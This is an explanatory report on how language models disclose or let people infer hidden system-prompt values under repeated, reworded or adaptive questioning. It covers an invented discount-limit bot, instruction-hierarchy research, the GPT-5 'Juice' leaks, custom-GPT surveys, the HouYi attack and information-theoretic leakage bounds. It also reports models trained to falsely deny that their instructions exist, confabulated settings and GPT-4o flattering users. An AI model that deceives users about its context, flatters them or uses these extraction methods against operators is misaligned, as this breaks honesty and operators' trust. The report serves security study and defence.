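# How language models give away hidden values under repeated questioning

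## Hidden values, confidentiality instructions and refusals

Companies that build chatbots, search assistants and customer-service agents on large language models usually steer them with written instructions that users never see. These instructions often contain values such as a price limit, an access code or a detail about the user, along with a line telling the model to keep them private. The model usually declines when somebody asks for such a value, but people have still extracted values by asking many times, by rewording the question, and by comparing answers that never mention the value.

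### How text reaches the model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

The context window is all the text a model reads when it produces a reply, including text the user cannot see. In a typical product, it starts with the system prompt, the text that the operator (whoever runs the product) places before the user's messages. After that, it contains the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and anything the product has fetched, such as a web page or a customer record.

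The operator's text, the user's messages and the model's replies form a single sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Special marker tokens show where each part begins and label it with what engineers call a role. A model learns these roles from further training on conversations in a fixed format. The guide gives the example of two chat models that started from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

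Roles are conventions that the model learns. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) contrasts them with architectural separation, in which the model's design would keep the operator's text apart from all other text. Models have no such separation, and complete separation would make the system prompt useless, because it works only by influencing what the model writes to the user.

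### A shop with a discount limit

Larkfield Boots, an invented shop, has a support bot. The bot's system prompt describes the returns policy and includes a setting named `discount_limit`, with the value 18. The bot may give an unhappy customer any discount up to that percentage, but a confidentiality instruction in the prompt forbids it from ever revealing the limit. The setting is a hidden variable, meaning a named setting or value that a model can use but that the operator has told it not to reveal.

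Larkfield cannot simply keep the number from the model. The bot has to accept a request for 15 percent and turn down one for 25, and it can do this reliably only if 18 is somewhere in the text it reads. (The shop could leave the number in an ordinary program that approves or rejects each offer, but then the bot would hold no secret.)

The confidentiality instruction appears in the same sequence as the number, a few tokens later. Like an instruction to be friendly, it changes the probabilities of what the model writes next, but the number stays unencrypted and accessible to the model. The size of the change depends on the model's training, the instruction's wording and the rest of the conversation.

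Confidentiality instructions vary in length and detail. One test in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used two short sentences, one giving a password and one ordering the model not to reveal it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave their models a random 16-character code and a much longer order, which ruled out poetry, metaphor, translation, riddles, acrostics and games, and told the model not to confirm or deny guesses. The list seems to be based on ways people got round shorter instructions. Even a detailed order is still only text, and security specialists do not rely on it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, warns against treating a system prompt as a secret and against storing passwords or access keys in one.

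### Where refusals come from

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to give what the user asked for. A model trained only on bulk text does not refuse consistently. Developers train it to do so in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example requests paired with the replies they want, and adjust it to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of reply that human judges prefer.

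Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied both steps to GPT-3.5 Turbo and described the data they used to train it to keep secrets. They had a language model write requests for the system prompt. To get the desired answers, they prompted a model to respond as if it could not see the system prompt. In one example, the user asks about the first message of the chat, and the model answers that the user's message is the first. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmless questions about its set-up, such as whether it can use a browser, so that it would not refuse every related question.

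In that example answer, the model falsely denies the existence of a text it has been given, so a denial from a model with this training is poor evidence that its context holds no secret. OpenAI's later *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, instead tells the model to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. It also rules out paraphrases and outlines from which a user could rebuild them. It compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but does not hand it over. OpenAI adds that its models in use do not yet fully match the document.

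Such refusals also depend on the model recognising what the user wants. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) argue in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* that most current defences react to explicit requests for disclosure in ordinary language. A Larkfield customer who haggles over a pair of boots does not make such a request.

### The instruction hierarchy and its limits

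The training on secrets was one part of a wider proposal. Wallace and colleagues thought that models were easy to subvert because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything from a web page or a tool. The model should follow a user's request that fits the operator's instructions, such as a request to reply in Spanish, and ignore or refuse one that conflicts with them.

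Wallace and colleagues reported that training a model on the instruction hierarchy improved its defence against system-prompt extraction by 63%. Its defence also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training data, including attempts to extract passwords. In a smaller comparison, more relevant to confidentiality instructions, they instead wrote the whole hierarchy into a system prompt, including an order not to reveal passwords or keys. This worked far less well than the training. The evidence comes from one model, now old, but it suggests that much of a written order's effect comes from what the model learned beforehand. The researchers expected that strong attacks would still succeed.

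OpenAI has since built the idea into its *Model Spec*, where the company's own rules outrank the operator's messages and those outrank the user's. (OpenAI calls the operator's text a developer message. Most researchers say system prompt.)

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives a reason why the habit is unreliable. The researchers tested whether models keep track of role markers at all. They put passages of web text inside each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded the words. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on that activity. They then ran it on a conversation that included the model's private reasoning, and found that the style of the text affected the result more than the label did. The classifier gave the private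 reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's.

They call this role confusion and also found a version of it in system prompts. The internal trace of "system" faded as the text went on, and inserting new system markers did not restore it. If that holds generally, Larkfield's bot has no reliable record of who wrote the confidentiality instruction and who wrote a later message that contradicts it.

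Applying these findings to hidden values is partly conjecture. Ye and colleagues probed four models of moderate size, and they studied attacks that smuggle in commands, with no confidentiality instruction to overcome. One experiment came close to the hidden-values case, with 1,000 attempts to make a model send out a private file. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the planted command as least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like one.

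A model that ranks its instructions correctly may still reveal a hidden value. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) compares models' written reasoning with their final replies and sorts the failures. In some cases the model misses an instruction in its reasoning, and in others it identifies both instructions but puts the wrong one first. It can also reach the right decision in its reasoning and fail to carry it out in the reply. At Larkfield, a bot with this last failure would conclude in its reasoning that the limit must stay private, then include the number 18 in its reply.

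*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies the same scheme to replies that completed neither the operator's task nor the competing one, and finds that this failure was the most common in eight of nine models. Before any extra training, six models produced exactly what the operator's task required in 9.7% to 55.0% of conflicts. These figures are not leak rates, because the conflicts were between two tasks with no secret involved, and only a complete match counted as success.

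### Disclosure and inference

Disclosure means that the hidden value appears in a reply, whether in whole, in part or in another form such as a translation. Inference means that someone works out the value from replies that don't contain it.

Suppose a Larkfield customer proposes one discount after another and the bot answers only yes or no. It accepts 18 percent and declines 19. The customer now knows the limit, although the bot has not stated it or broken any rule about offers. Researchers usually treat the extraction of a system prompt as a failure of the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) does so when the extraction leads to behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Here, the bot did what both the operator and the customer wanted. A model that ranked instructions perfectly would reveal the limit just as fast. The bot could prevent this only by making its offers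 depend less on the limit, which would make the setting somewhat less useful.

Other hidden variables don't need to affect a model's answers. For example, a bot that only stores an access code can answer questions about boots without using the code. Experiments can test whether the code affects those answers anyway. One possible sign is suppression, a model's tendency to produce a protected value less often than chance.

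Many tests measure only disclosure, probably because it is easier to measure. In their password tests, Wallace and colleagues counted how often the secret word appeared in the output, so a reply that spelled the word backwards would be counted as safe.

It also matters whether the value is in the context window or in the model's weights, the billions of numerical settings that training adjusts. Larkfield's limit is only in the context window. The shop can change it to 20, and if it deletes the line, new conversations start without the number. Knowledge from training is in the weights, so it is available in every conversation, but there is no passage of text to copy it from. Researchers have trained secrets into models to study that case, but a leak from the weights does not establish that a line in a system prompt would leak, or the reverse. Values in the context are easier to test, because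 an experimenter can replace 18 with 12, leave everything else the same and see whether the replies change.

### Structured pressure, and who applies it

Structured pressure is a planned series of questions. The person asking usually has black-box access, which means they can send messages and read replies but cannot see probabilities or the model's internals. Sahu and colleagues assume such an attacker, who cannot edit the system prompt or read the server's memory. Ye and colleagues' classifiers take the model's internal activity as input, so an outsider could not run them on a commercial chatbot.

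The simplest approach is to ask the same question repeatedly. Software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question in a new conversation can get a different reply. If a bot reveals the hidden value once in 200 attempts on average, a tester who asks ten times will probably miss the leak, but someone who uses a script to ask a thousand times will almost certainly find it.

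A questioner can also reword the request. Sahu and colleagues found that adding a single term to a request could change its success rate substantially, and that two requests with the same meaning often had different outcomes across models. A model's refusal of one wording is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another.

In the remaining form of pressure, the questioner chooses each question based on earlier replies, as the haggling customer does by going higher after a yes and lower after a no. Each message may look harmless on its own, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to catch.

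People try to extract hidden values for different reasons. Attackers may want the value itself, if it is a password or a key, or the operator's business rules. Wallace and colleagues add that knowing a system prompt helps with further attacks. Many other people seem to ask out of curiosity. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of system prompts that strangers have extracted from more than 30 AI products, which are among the more popular kinds of page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users of GPT-5 have also reported getting the model to reveal internal settings.

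Auditors send much the same messages with permission, and they can check whether the value they extract is right because they usually planted it themselves. A stranger who gets a setting's name and number from a live product often has nothing to compare them with, and a model can produce a plausible setting that does not exist.

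## Reports from deployed systems

The clearest reports of named hidden variables in a commercial product concern OpenAI's GPT-5. In August 2025, a user named Tommy Hughes got the model to print what looked like a hidden system prompt for the API, the interface programmers use to send requests from their own software. The text included the date, some formatting advice, and two settings. One was a "desired oververbosity" of 3, on a scale from 1 (minimal) to 10 (as detailed as possible). The other, "Juice: 64", had no explanation.

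In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the text along with some quick tests. He asked the model for the current date, and it answered correctly. A model's weights cannot contain today's date, so something in the context window must have supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French, so his prompt evidently did not replace the hidden text.

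Willison also asked the model about its "oververbosity" without mentioning a number or scale. The model replied that it adjusts its level of detail and that the current setting was concise, about 3 out of 10. That agrees with the published text, which he could not confirm but suspected was accurate, partly because a GitHub search found similar wording in earlier leaks from ChatGPT.

Suppose a model with the setting in its context would answer 3 nine times in ten, and a model without it, having just described itself as concise, would answer 3 three times in ten. An answer of 3 would then triple the odds that the setting is real. Both rates are guesses, and Willison did not measure the second. His date test is much stronger evidence, but only that some hidden text exists.

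If the leak is accurate, it also shows that a model can refuse some questions about its prompt and answer others. Willison found GPT-5 very resistant to sharing the details of its prompt, but it answered a question about one setting without objecting. The published text includes no confidentiality instruction, so the resistance probably came from training.

### Matching the numbers to documented controls

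OpenAI publicly documents the controls that these settings seem to represent. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* lists a `verbosity` parameter with the values low, medium and high, and a `reasoning_effort` parameter that affects how much the model reasons before it answers. According to the *GPT-5 prompting guide*, verbosity influences the length of the final answer but not the length of the thinking. The leaked line likewise applies oververbosity to the final answer and excludes "analysis". Juice would then be the reasoning effort, written as a number.

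The guides confirm that the controls exist but don't confirm either number. A later guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, comes closest, stating that the verbosity parameter defines a token range "at the system prompt level". OpenAI's software therefore probably turns the programmer's choice into a line of hidden text.

Similar settings had appeared in leaks from o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. A public collection of leaked prompts on the documentation site Mintlify includes an o3 text, dated June 2025, with a "Yap score" for how wordy an answer should be and an instruction not to share the exact contents of any part of the text. Another page of the collection, *API models*, gives o3's API a Yap score of 8192 and lists values for Juice. Nobody has verified these texts.

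Reports continued with later models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user posted a table that matches each documented level to a hidden number. For verbosity, low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5. Another thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, contains a prompt attributed to GPT-5.2 that sets oververbosity to 3 and Juice to 25.

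Some of the evidence comes from the ChatGPT website and does not depend on a model's reply. Geekflare's *ChatGPT May Soon Allow You to Pick How Hard It Thinks* reported that Tibor Blaho, who looks for unreleased features, had found a hidden menu there with a number beside each level of "thinking effort". OpenAI had not explained the numbers. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests new tools for effort control and conversation branching* described the same menu and called the quantity "juice". When OpenAI released the control in September, TechBriefly's *OpenAI rolls out toggle for GPT-5 Thinking effort levels* (2025) gave a higher number for the Extended level.

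| Model and product | Reported effort number | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| o3 in ChatGPT | 128 | Leaked text |
| o3 in the API, high effort | 512 | Leaked text |
| GPT-5 in the API | 64 | Leaked text |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | Light 5, Standard 18, Extended 48 (later 64), Max or Heavy 200 | Menu in the web app, then press reports |
| GPT-5.1 in the API | None 0, low 16, medium 64, high 256 | Forum post, method not given |
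| GPT-5.2 in the API, effort "none" | 25 | Forum post |

The figures partly agree. GPT-5's documented default effort is medium, and its leaked value matches the one for medium in the GPT-5.1 table. The GPT-5.2 figure is odder, because an effort of "none" should mean no reasoning. The user who posted it claims that the model still reasons a little at that level and that OpenAI's usage counts omit this reasoning until it passes 128 tokens. If so, a programmer could not check the claim from an ordinary bill.

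A tester who tries to reproduce a leaked value a month later may get a different number even if both replies are accurate, because the provider may have changed the setting in between. In early 2026, OpenAI lowered the Extended thinking level for GPT-5.2 by mistake and restored it on 4 February, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company also says it periodically adjusts default thinking times.

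### How a reported setting can be false

A model can invent the answer, because a question that assumes a setting exists makes a reply with a value quite likely. If someone asks the Larkfield bot for its "patience score", which the shop never wrote, the bot may well reply that its score is 8 out of 10. Researchers call such an answer a confabulation, and it has the same tone as a real disclosure.

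Language models' answers are especially unreliable when the questions are about the model itself. Willison (2025) complained about how badly language model products answer questions about themselves. He thought this unsurprising, because a model's training data predates the product. That data contains plenty about earlier models but little about the current model's configuration.

A real leak can also contaminate later ones. Leaked prompts stay online in public collections, and developers may include them in training data. A later model could then reproduce an old prompt from its training instead of the one in its context window. This may have happened with "oververbosity", since the term was on GitHub before Willison asked about it. The prompt attributed to GPT-5 in ChatGPT lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, a year before the date on the o3 leak, which is evidence against this. But that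 prompt is unconfirmed, and developers can use newer text in the later stages of training.

If a questioner mentions the word "juice" or the number 64, a reply that repeats it is no evidence that it was in the prompt. A product with web search can also supply these details by fetching an article about the leak and placing it in the context window.

Çıtak (2025), in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak*, reported that readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News doubted whether anyone could reproduce the ChatGPT version of the text and suggested that it might be a planted fake. OpenAI had not confirmed that the text was genuine. Çıtak adds that OpenAI's launch material described a system that routes requests among several models, which seemed inconsistent with a single prompt. That objection is weak, because each model could still have its own prompt.

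### Checking a value from outside

The easiest check is to repeat the question in a fresh session, with web search and saved memories switched off. Within one conversation, a number the model invented at the start may influence its later replies. A new session removes that influence and also catches one-off inventions. Separate sessions can still agree on a false answer, because models produce some numbers more often than others. If a model chose at random among ten numbers, five sessions would all agree only once in 10,000 tries, but if a model without the setting says 3 in 60% of sessions, five sessions will all give 3 about 8% of the time. A prompt recited from the training data could also be the same in every session.

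A model can easily invent the same digit twice, but several hundred words that come out identical in separate sessions are almost certainly a copy of something. The model might still be reproducing text from its weights rather than its prompt, so agreement is more convincing for an obscure product whose prompt has never been public.

The tester can also avoid naming the variable. If the model mentions "oververbosity" in reply to a general question about its configuration, the word did not come from the question. Willison's question about the date worked this way, with the added advantage that he already knew the answer. If the tester has to name the variable, they can ask a control question about a made-up setting, such as the "patience score", to see how readily the model makes up values. If it confidently reports values for several made-up settings, there is little reason to believe the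 value it reports for the setting being tested.

When several people independently get the same answer from a model, that answer is less likely to come from one person's faked screenshot or mistake. Their agreement is less useful for ruling out the model's own errors, because the model may give everyone the same confabulation. The askers are also often less independent than they look, because people who have read about a leak tend to borrow its vocabulary for their questions. News coverage has the same weakness. Windows Report's *You can now choose how hard GPT-5 can "think" in ChatGPT* took its four juice values from BleepingComputer, so the two articles count as one observation.

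For settings like Juice, the most informative check is to change the documented parameter. A tester sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, asks the same question each time, and checks whether the reported number changes. A model that was reciting a leak or repeating a word from the question would normally give the same number at every level. If the answers follow the parameter over many fresh sessions, with the levels tested in random order, something the model has access to is changing with it.

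The test does not quite prove that the number is real. The hidden text might contain the word "medium", which the model then converts into a number of its own. The GPT-5.1 table looks like the result of this kind of test, and its effort values above zero increase by a factor of four at each step. A designer might have chosen that pattern, but a model might also have invented it. The user did not describe the method, so the table is a lead for other testers to follow up.

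Artificial Analysis (2025), which benchmarks models, found that GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at high effort as at minimal effort. This is evidence from outside the conversation that the effort setting has a large effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the hidden text expresses medium effort as 64.

A statement from the company is even stronger evidence. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users absurdly. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI said that the launch system message had caused unintended behaviour and that the company had found an antidote. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares leaked copies from before and after the fix. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone, which is a plausible cause of the flattery. McLaughlin confirmed that a system message existed and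 affected the model's behaviour, but he did not vouch for the leaked wording.

### Surveys of custom GPTs

Researchers have tested large numbers of custom GPTs to measure how common leaks are, which single cases cannot show. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that members of the public set up with their own instructions and files and offer in OpenAI's store. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of about 5% from a list of 349,000 and removed those no longer available, which left 14,904. They used a program to send prepared requests for seven kinds of misbehaviour, including revealing the instructions, and scored each reply as vulnerable or not vulnerable.

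The researchers report that 92.20% of the GPTs leaked their instructions, or 92.90% in the body of the paper. The second figure is easier to trace. The counts for the nine store categories add up to 4,318 leaking GPTs, and the percentages beside them imply that the researchers tested about 4,650, which gives 92.9%. They say they considered only 200 GPTs in each of two categories, which probably explains most of the gap between 4,650 and 14,904. The sample is still large, but the headline figure of 14,904 overstates it by a factor of about three.

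More seriously, the researchers describe no comparison between the leaked text and the real instructions, which only the creators have, so some of the 4,318 may have printed an invented or partial prompt. Sending each request several times would have helped, for the reason given above about long texts. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), which covers the top-ranked GPTs in each category, counts an attack as successful if the GPT outputs its prompt as instructed, and analyses the consistency of the output separately.

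Ogundoyin and colleagues also relied on self-reports, which models can confabulate. To find out why 21 GPTs had resisted all seven attacks, they asked those GPTs which OpenAI model they ran on. Eleven did not disclose it, and the other ten answered GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The GPTs that had failed every test gave the same two answers. The researchers concluded that the underlying model does not by itself determine resistance and that the creators of the 21 had added protective instructions. Both conclusions are weakly supported, because the answers about models were unverified and the 21 GPTs had, by definition, not revealed their instructions.

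The 92% leak rate for custom GPTs is often a poor guide to how well refusals hold up. The survey did not separate GPTs whose creators had asked for confidentiality from those whose creators had never thought about it and which therefore had no protection to overcome. The researchers also sent the same requests to eight of OpenAI's own models, none of which leaked a system prompt. OpenAI may have included protective instructions that most creators left out, or its models may be trained to guard OpenAI's own text more carefully. Either way, the leaks from custom GPTs seem to reflect missing protection at least as much as failed protection. An earlier study that Ogundoyin and colleagues cite found nearly 90% of some 7,000 GPTs open to the same kind of leak.

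### An earlier test on commercial applications

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined products that companies had built on language models. They first tried known attacks on ten commercial applications, five times each, and had partial success on only two. Many of the applications treated the user's message as material to analyse, so they analysed any command inside it instead of following it. Others required a fixed format, or worked in several steps and ran out of time.

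The researchers then built an automated attack called HouYi. It sends ordinary messages to learn what the application does, then uses another language model to write a request that resembles normal input but is meant to make the application ignore the operator's instructions. After each reply, it revises the request and tries again. The attack worked on 31 of 36 applications. Ten of the companies behind them, including the note-taking service Notion, confirmed the findings.

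Liu and colleagues counted an application as vulnerable if they could extract its prompt or make it do unrelated work for free, so not all of the 31 successes are stolen prompts. They acknowledge that in the pilot study they did not check whether a printed prompt was "correct or hallucinated". The companies' confirmations make the main result more reliable than outside testing alone would, though the models behind these products are long out of date. In a later audit of 363 models, the researchers planted the secrets themselves, so they could check whether the extracted text was correct.

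### What developers say about confidentiality

OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to protect confidential instructions, but it also states that a model's behaviour cannot mitigate every risk and that the document is one part of a wider safety strategy. Ogundoyin and colleagues go further and tell creators to store sensitive data outside the prompt.

Programmers who pay for the API write their own system prompts and want to know what other text the model receives, so they use extracted prompts in place of missing documentation. Willison asked OpenAI to document the hidden text and said he would be much more comfortable with it if he knew exactly what it contained. The forum user who posted the GPT-5.2 prompt objected that OpenAI's instructions on tone interfere with applications that don't need a friendly chat partner, and the thread's title is a complaint that the injected date spoils evaluations.

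Other companies disclose more. Anthropic publishes the main system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI has posted prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub. Publication leaves little reason to extract these prompts, but it lets researchers check an extraction word by word against the original. This test works best soon after a company changes its prompt, before any model could have learned the new version in training.

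## Theory: why many small answers add up to the secret

A customer who haggles with the Larkfield bot gets a yes or a no each time, and no single answer has to reveal the discount limit. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, provides a way to measure how much the answers reveal together. It gives a minimum number of answers that a questioner needs to find the limit, and it shows what a model would have to do to reveal nothing.

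### Bits and uncertainty

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If a hidden value is equally likely to be any of K possibilities, the uncertainty about it is log₂ K bits, roughly the number of times K must be halved to reach 1. For a limit that could be any whole percentage from 0 to 99, that is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. A yes/no answer gives at most one bit, so six answers are not always enough to identify the limit, but seven truthful answers are enough if each question splits the remaining values roughly in half.

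Suppose the customer asks for 50 percent off and the bot declines, so the limit is between 0 and 49. The bot then declines 25 percent, accepts 12 and accepts 18, which leaves the values from 18 to 24. After it declines 21 and 19, only 18 remains. That took six answers, and a less lucky customer would have needed seven. Starting at 1 percent and going up one point at a time would have taken 19.

A questioner can identify a long secret from relatively few yes/no answers, because each extra answer doubles the number of values they can tell apart. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues hid a random 16-character code. If each character could be any of 62 letters and digits, the code would have about 95 bits of uncertainty, so 96 truthful yes/no answers would be enough to identify it, even though nobody could guess it.

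Real values are rarely all equally likely. If the customer thinks there is an even chance that the limit is 20, and the other 99 values share the rest equally, the uncertainty falls to about 4.3 bits. (The general formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each value.)

A reply in ordinary language can leak much more than one bit, and a reply that states the secret reveals all of it. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives a general lower bound on the number of queries needed, which is the uncertainty about the secret, in bits, divided by the average number of bits each reply leaks.

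### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the bot gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, at random. The errors add −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.722 bits, of uncertainty to each answer, so an answer carries about 0.278 bits instead of 1. If the customer has already narrowed the limit to eight values, 3 bits of uncertainty remain, and 3 divided by 0.278 is 10.8. The customer needs at least about 11 answers on average, compared with three from a truthful bot.

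Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this reasoning to attacks on language models. They show that n replies can reveal at most n times the maximum for a single reply, even if the questioner chooses each question based on earlier replies. Simple methods need more answers than the minimum. For example, a customer who asked each of the three halving questions seven times and went with the majority would use 21 answers and find the right value about 90% of the time.

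Their headline formula is less reliable. It puts the minimum number of queries at log₂(1/ε) divided by the bits per reply, where ε is the error rate the attacker will tolerate. For one yes/no fact and an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a minimum of ten truthful answers, when one is enough. Their separate formula for a value with many possibilities does not have this fault.

Repetition helps only if the errors are random. If the bot wrongly accepts 21 percent every time, asking again will not correct the error. Random errors make the answers useless only when the bot is wrong 50 percent of the time. A bot that is wrong 80 percent of the time is as informative as one that is wrong 20 percent of the time, because a customer who knows the error rate can reverse every answer.

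Reversed signals of this kind occur in practice. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gave models a secret word, told them to avoid anything associated with it, and asked them for a story. A guesser then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret word. When GPT-5.4 was both writer and guesser, it picked correctly 8.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from chance. Its stories stayed so far from the secret that the other story usually looked like the better match. Reversing its choices would make 91% of them correct.

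### A hundred tries at a rare slip

Suppose the bot reveals the value with a small probability p each time it is asked, and otherwise refuses. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n tries reveals the value is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99% refusal rate is therefore weak protection, because the bot reveals the value within 100 tries with probability 63%, and within 300 tries with probability 95%.

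Tries are independent if each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others, but real tries often aren't. Even in fresh conversations, where earlier refusals can't influence the next reply, the chance of a leak can average 1% but vary widely between bots or wordings. If one bot in a hundred always leaks and the other 99 never do, 100 tries against a randomly chosen bot have only a 1% chance of producing a leak. Similarly, if only one wording in a hundred works, trying all hundred is certain to succeed, but repeating any of the other 99 never will.

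Models also repeat themselves. When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes instead of stories, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of 15 secret words, so a hundred requests for such a joke would reveal little more about the secret than one request would.

The questioner also has to recognise the slip. A single 18 among 99 refusals is easy to spot, but if the bot also invents a number in 20 of its replies, the customer has 21 numbers and no obvious way to tell which one is real.

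### When replies reveal nothing

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon defined a cipher as perfectly secret if an enemy who intercepts the coded message assigns the same probability to every possible original as before. Reyzin proves in his cryptography lecture notes, *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, that this is equivalent to requiring that, for any given coded message, every original has the same probability of producing it.

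For a hidden variable, the condition becomes: for every permitted question, the distribution of replies is the same for every value of the secret. The distribution is the full set of possible replies with their probabilities. Bayes' rule shows why this is enough:

P(value | reply) = P(value) × P(reply | value) / P(reply)

If a reply is equally probable under every value, P(reply | value) equals P(reply), so the two cancel in Bayes' rule and the questioner learns nothing about the value. Reyzin notes that his definitions cover only a single message. A questioner can ask about the same value many times, so each new reply must be equally probable under every value, given the conversation so far.

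Without perfect secrecy, small amounts of information accumulate. Shannon considered a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. After 15 letters of coded English, many original messages are usually still plausible, but after about 30 there is generally only one.

A refusal meets the condition only if it is equally likely, and takes the same form, whatever the value is. Suppose the value is 18, and the bot refuses to comment on that guess but says no to every other. If there are 100 equally likely values, the reply to the first guess carries only about 0.08 bits, but a customer who works through the list will reach the refusal after about 50 guesses on average. Researchers have looked for such selective refusals in real models. Even if the bot refuses the right guess 95% of the time and wrong ones 90% of the time, a couple of hundred tries at each guess would usually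 reveal the difference. A refusal's length and tone can also give the value away if they vary with it.

Avoiding the value can also give it away. Suppose the bot produces random numbers from 0 to 99 evenly, except that it never writes 18. In lists of 1,000 numbers, any other given number would be missing from only about one list in 26,000, so the gap at 18 would be obvious. To keep the limit perfectly secret, the bot would have to write 18 as often as it would if the limit were 40. An order never to output the value therefore conflicts with perfect secrecy whenever the value could be part of an ordinary answer.

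The stock jokes come close to meeting the condition. The guesser did no better than chance on them, though this doesn't prove Holtzman and West's conclusion that short jokes leak nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 told a different joke for the other four secret words, and it told that same joke when it had no secret. If the same words always produced the same joke, the choice of joke would carry about 0.8 bits of information about the secret, but a guesser with no earlier examples could not interpret it. The split may also have been due to chance.

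A model whose replies must depend on its hidden value cannot fully meet the condition. Larkfield's bot, for example, should accept a request for 15 percent if its limit is 18 and decline it if its limit is 12. A cipher's intended reader has a key that the enemy lacks, but Larkfield's honest customers have no key, so a snooping customer can learn whatever an honest one can from an answer.

Coarser offers would leak less. If the bot approved only multiples of ten, a customer could learn only which band of ten contains the limit, which is 3.3 of the 6.6 bits. But the bot could then never offer an unhappy customer 15 percent.

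### The predicate inference game

Cryptographers often define security as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, do this for values in a context window. The attacker tries to learn a predicate, a yes/no fact about the context such as "the limit is at least 20". The game has four steps:

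1. The challenger draws a model and a context at random, each from a known range of possibilities. The context contains the secret.
2. The attacker chooses a permitted question, and the challenger returns the model's reply. They repeat this k times.
3. The attacker guesses yes or no.
4. The attacker wins if the guess matches the context.

The rules don't require the model to state the secret, so the game covers both disclosure and inference, and a model could refuse every direct request and still lose. Identifying a value with m possibilities takes log₂ m predicates, rounded up, so seven games would cover Larkfield's limit.

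Before the game, the attacker writes contexts with known secrets, sends them to the same model, and records how often each kind of reply appears when the predicate is true and when it is false. During the game, the attacker applies the likelihood rule by multiplying the recorded probabilities of the observed replies, once for "true" and once for "false", and picking the answer with the larger product.

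Suppose the Larkfield bot, when asked about hiking boots, mentions the sale in 30% of replies if the limit is at least 20 and in 20% if it is lower. The attacker asks three times, and the first and third replies mention the sale. The probability of this sequence is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063 if the limit is at least 20 and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 if it is lower, which favours a limit of at least 20 by about two to one. If 30 of 100 replies mentioned the sale, the evidence would favour a limit of at least 20 by about 17 to one, even though none of the replies mentioned the limit.

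The strategy that Fairoze and colleagues call optimal is optimal only under certain conditions. If one answer is much more likely before the attacker sees any replies, the attacker should take that into account too. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the replies as independent once the predicate is known, although they all come from the same context. Limits of 20 and 60 both count as "at least 20" but could produce different replies.

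The attack works with only black-box access but requires some prior knowledge. In the experiments with numbers, the attacker had to know which model was in use and how many digits the secret had. The hidden text also had to mark the specific value as confidential, because a general instruction to be discreet gave the decoder nothing to detect.

### Secrets that a model chooses for itself

Sometimes the supposed secret is not in the context window. A chatbot that hosts a game of Hangman, for example, has to choose the word itself, and the user then guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model without private memory cannot guarantee both that the word stays hidden (at least two words still fit the conversation) and that its answers stay consistent (every answer agrees with one fixed word).

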